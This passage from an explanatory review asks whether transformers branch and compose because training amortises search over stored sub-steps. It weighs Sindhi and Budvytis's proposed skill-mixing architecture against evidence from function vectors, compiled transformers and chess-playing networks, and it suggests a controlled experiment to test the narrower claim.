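Training can also amortise written search. Sandmann and colleagues compare reasoning models to Leela, whose network learns from the searches it helped to guide. A language model likewise guides a search through possible chains of thought, and reinforcement learning then trains it on the chains that succeeded. Each round of training makes the model more likely to take good steps without further trial and error.

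### Does amortised search explain branching and composition?

All this suggests, more broadly, that transformers can branch and compose because training has amortised a search over stored sub-steps. In this view, the network has a library of small operations and has learned in training which sequence of them a given problem needs, so it no longer has to try the alternatives.

Sindhi and Budvytis (2024), in *Task agnostic architecture for algorithm induction via implicit composition*, provide most of the premises. Algorithm induction means learning an algorithm from examples and storing it in the network's weights. Their paper proposes a design and reports no experiments. The input contains code for skills the system has already learned, together with a memory, and a transformer layer executes this code one instruction at a time, much like the looped computers described earlier. To build a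 new skill, the system repeatedly updates its state S with a weighted mixture of the skills it has. In simplified form:

S(next) = Σₖ αₖ · skillₖ(S)

A language model proposes the weights αₖ, and either gradient descent or a tree search adjusts them. If one weight is 1 and the rest are 0, the system has chosen a branch, and repeating the update composes skills. But a mixture of skills can be meaningless. For example, if one skill sets the next line of the program to 4 and another sets it to 10, equal weights send the program to line 7. Sindhi and Budvytis acknowledge that composition is a discrete choice and that methods such as tree search may suit it better than gradient descent.

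They start from the premise that a sequence of instructions can express the solution to any task. This is a safe assumption for tasks a computer can do, and the hand-written transformers show that the architecture can execute such sequences. But a trained network doesn't necessarily solve a task by following instructions. Ruoss and colleagues' transformer approximates the results of Stockfish's program, but nobody has found that program inside it.

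The next premise is that trained transformers already build solutions from fragments of algorithms they have learned. Sindhi and Budvytis argue that GPT-4's ability to learn new tasks from a prompt is hard to explain otherwise. Function vectors support part of this premise, but they aren't evidence of search, because no experiment has shown that the attention heads that produce them compare alternative sequences of operations. Narrow heuristics could also explain some of GPT-4's success on new tasks.

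The evidence for composition in a single forward pass is mixed. Models do combine facts and operations in new ways, but the small networks that Zhang and colleagues studied could do so only when they had already used the second fact as a second step. Sindhi and Budvytis themselves say that the main thing current networks still lack is an efficient way to compose learned sub-steps within the forward pass. That is an argument for building a new architecture, and it counts against the idea that ordinary transformers get their abilities from such a process.

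Even if all the premises were true, branching and composition would not require amortised search. Compiled transformers do both without any training. The small network that learned when to store and when to ignore a symbol branches by changing where it attends, and its training data came from a simple rule that required no search. Amortised search seems to depend on mechanisms for branching and composition rather than explain them, since a network that has learned which step to take next still needs a way to carry out that choice. Attention and feed-forward blocks provide this, and training on the results of a search is one way to teach a network to use them.

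The claim also changes meaning with the definition of search. In the broadest sense, every trained network, even one that has memorised its training data, amortises a search, because gradient descent searches for good weights. The claim is then true but doesn't explain branching. A narrower definition requires the training examples to come from a procedure that compares candidates. Under that definition, the claim describes Leela and the transformer trained by Ruoss and colleagues well. It fits ordinary language models less well, because only a minority of their training text, such as proofs and chess games, records the results of people's searches.

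To test the narrower version, researchers could teach two networks the same operations, then train one on sequences found by search and the other on equally varied sequences generated without search. If only the first network could combine the operations in new ways, amortised search would be part of the explanation. If both could, the variety of the training data would be the simpler explanation, as it was for the general rules in Li and Webb's experiments. None of the experiments described here makes this comparison, and in 2025 Eberle and colleagues wrote that studies of the algorithms language models learn were "sparse".
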